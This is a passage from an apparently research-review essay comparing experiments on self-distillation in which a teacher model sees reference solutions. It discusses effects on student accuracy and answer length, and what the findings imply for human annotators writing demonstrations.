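| SFT on correct solutions | −5.65 | +2.06 |
| SFT on wrong solutions | +0.56 | +0.93 |
| Teacher sees correct solutions | +1.95 | +3.69 |
| Teacher sees wrong solutions | +1.95 | +2.98 |

Wrong solutions worked about as well as right ones when only the teacher saw them. Both kinds moved the student's probabilities in nearly the same direction, and the differences were greatest near the end of an attempt. In 69% of attempts, the student reached the 1,024-token limit before giving an answer, so the wrong answer had little chance to matter. The wrong solutions were also probably close to correct, since the stronger model had solved each of these problems at least once.

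On problems with images, SFT worked better with correct demonstrations than with wrong ones, as expected, but on text problems the correct demonstrations did more harm. Something other than correctness must have caused the drop on text problems, which is another reason not to judge demonstrations only by whether they are right.

Hossain and colleagues tested where the solution gives the teacher an advantage by cutting the student's attempts off partway and having each copy of the 1.7-billion-parameter model finish them. On attempts that had originally failed, the teacher reached the right answer 77% of the time and the student 37%. On attempts that had succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%. The solution therefore matters most where the student's prompt lacks the information behind the teacher's choice of a different step.

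They then trained mainly on successful attempts and replaced the solution in the teacher's prompt with another of the student's own attempts, usually one that had not reached a verified answer. Average accuracy rose by 3.2 to 3.8 points across three model sizes. With the usual method, the gain shrank from 3.05 points for the smallest model to 0.14 for the largest. This resembles removing unknown claims from volunteers' answers, because it keeps the examples that teach what the student can use without the missing context.

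*PAST* reports a larger gain from giving the teacher more hidden context. The teacher sees the solution and the student's complete attempt, and is trained to correct the student's failures while staying close to what the student would write. Average accuracy reached 48.4%, compared with 42.8% for ordinary self-distillation. So extra context can help, provided the teacher turns it into advice the student can follow.

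*Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents the most radical challenge to this method. In its experiments, training Qwen3-1.7B to move towards a teacher that had seen the solution shortened its answers from about 3,900 to 2,500 tokens and lowered its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 14.8% to 9.4%. A popular version of self-distillation limits how much each possible token can add to the loss, which can remove the pull towards the tokens the teacher favours. Students trained with this limit moved away from the teacher and improved.

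When He, Li and colleagues trained models to move away from the teacher, the effect was much stronger. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 26.5% to 73.8%, and its answers became 3.8 times as long. When the teacher was shown solutions to unrelated problems instead, accuracy still reached 71.5%. The researchers conclude that an informed teacher controls how much a student reasons but teaches it no knowledge.

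This strengthens the case that length explains much of the damage Kim and colleagues found. But Qwen's thinking mode was off during all the training and testing, which left plenty of room to improve by reasoning for longer. Hossain and colleagues, following a protocol with that mode on, found that the same 8B model scored 75.1% before any training. The new method may mostly have restored a way of working that the model already had. Longer answers also did not always help, since with a stronger push they grew until they hit the 32,000-token limit and accuracy fell to zero.

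Most of the smaller gains in these papers are uncertain. *One Symptom, Three Levers* reports that scores on a 30-question test can differ by up to 15 points between random seeds, and that Qwen models sometimes improve even with a random training signal. The review also reports that the same hidden information can harm models trained to reason at length and help those trained only to follow instructions, so no single figure would describe the effect of an informed teacher on all models.

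### What carries over to human writers

The closest human counterpart to the informed copy is someone who writes a solution with the answer key open. They can easily leave out the dead ends and checks that a reader without the key would need. Kim and colleagues' SFT experiment is the most relevant to human demonstrations, because annotators also provide finished text. Annotators can't provide probabilities for 150,000 possible tokens at every point in a student's attempt, so the finding that showing a teacher wrong solutions is harmless doesn't mean that developers can safely use wrong human demonstrations.

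Asking well-informed annotators to sound less sure would probably not be enough. When asked, the informed copy added some expressions of doubt, but it did not recreate the search for a solution that normally produces them. An annotator who has read the answer would likewise have to pretend not to know which approaches fail. Developers could instead record people working on a problem before they look up the solution, including the mistakes they correct. The unaided answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment were also produced without the solution, and training on them did little damage.

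Experts could also correct the model's own attempts. *One Symptom, Three Levers* describes a comparison in which the teacher saw either a complete reference solution or a critique that kept the student's correct steps and rewrote only the wrong ones. Accuracy was 5.27 points higher with the critique. A model wrote the critiques in that experiment, but human experts could write them too, and they would not need to guess which steps the student finds difficult.

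Replacing stated confidence with a measured success rate also suits human demonstrations. If an annotator writes "I am certain", software could test how often the model gets the answer right and change the wording to match. Annotators can't see what a model knows, and with this method they don't need to. But the method requires answers that software can check, or a reliable substitute such as agreement between repeated attempts.

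Other findings apply less well here, because nearly all these experiments measure reasoning, mostly in mathematics, rather than factual recall. A student that keeps working on a maths problem may find the solution, but reasoning can't produce a fact it never learned. FLAME's pilot with document-based biographies is closer to factual recall, though its effect under SFT was small.

People differ from the models they teach in knowledge, skills and habits of phrasing, as well as in context. An experiment with identical copies therefore shows what hidden context can do by itself, but not how much of the damage it would cause in, say, a doctor's demonstrations.

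The shop's model could not work out where a parcel is by reasoning for longer or writing "wait" and "maybe" more often. Doubt would help only if it led the model to ask for the order number.
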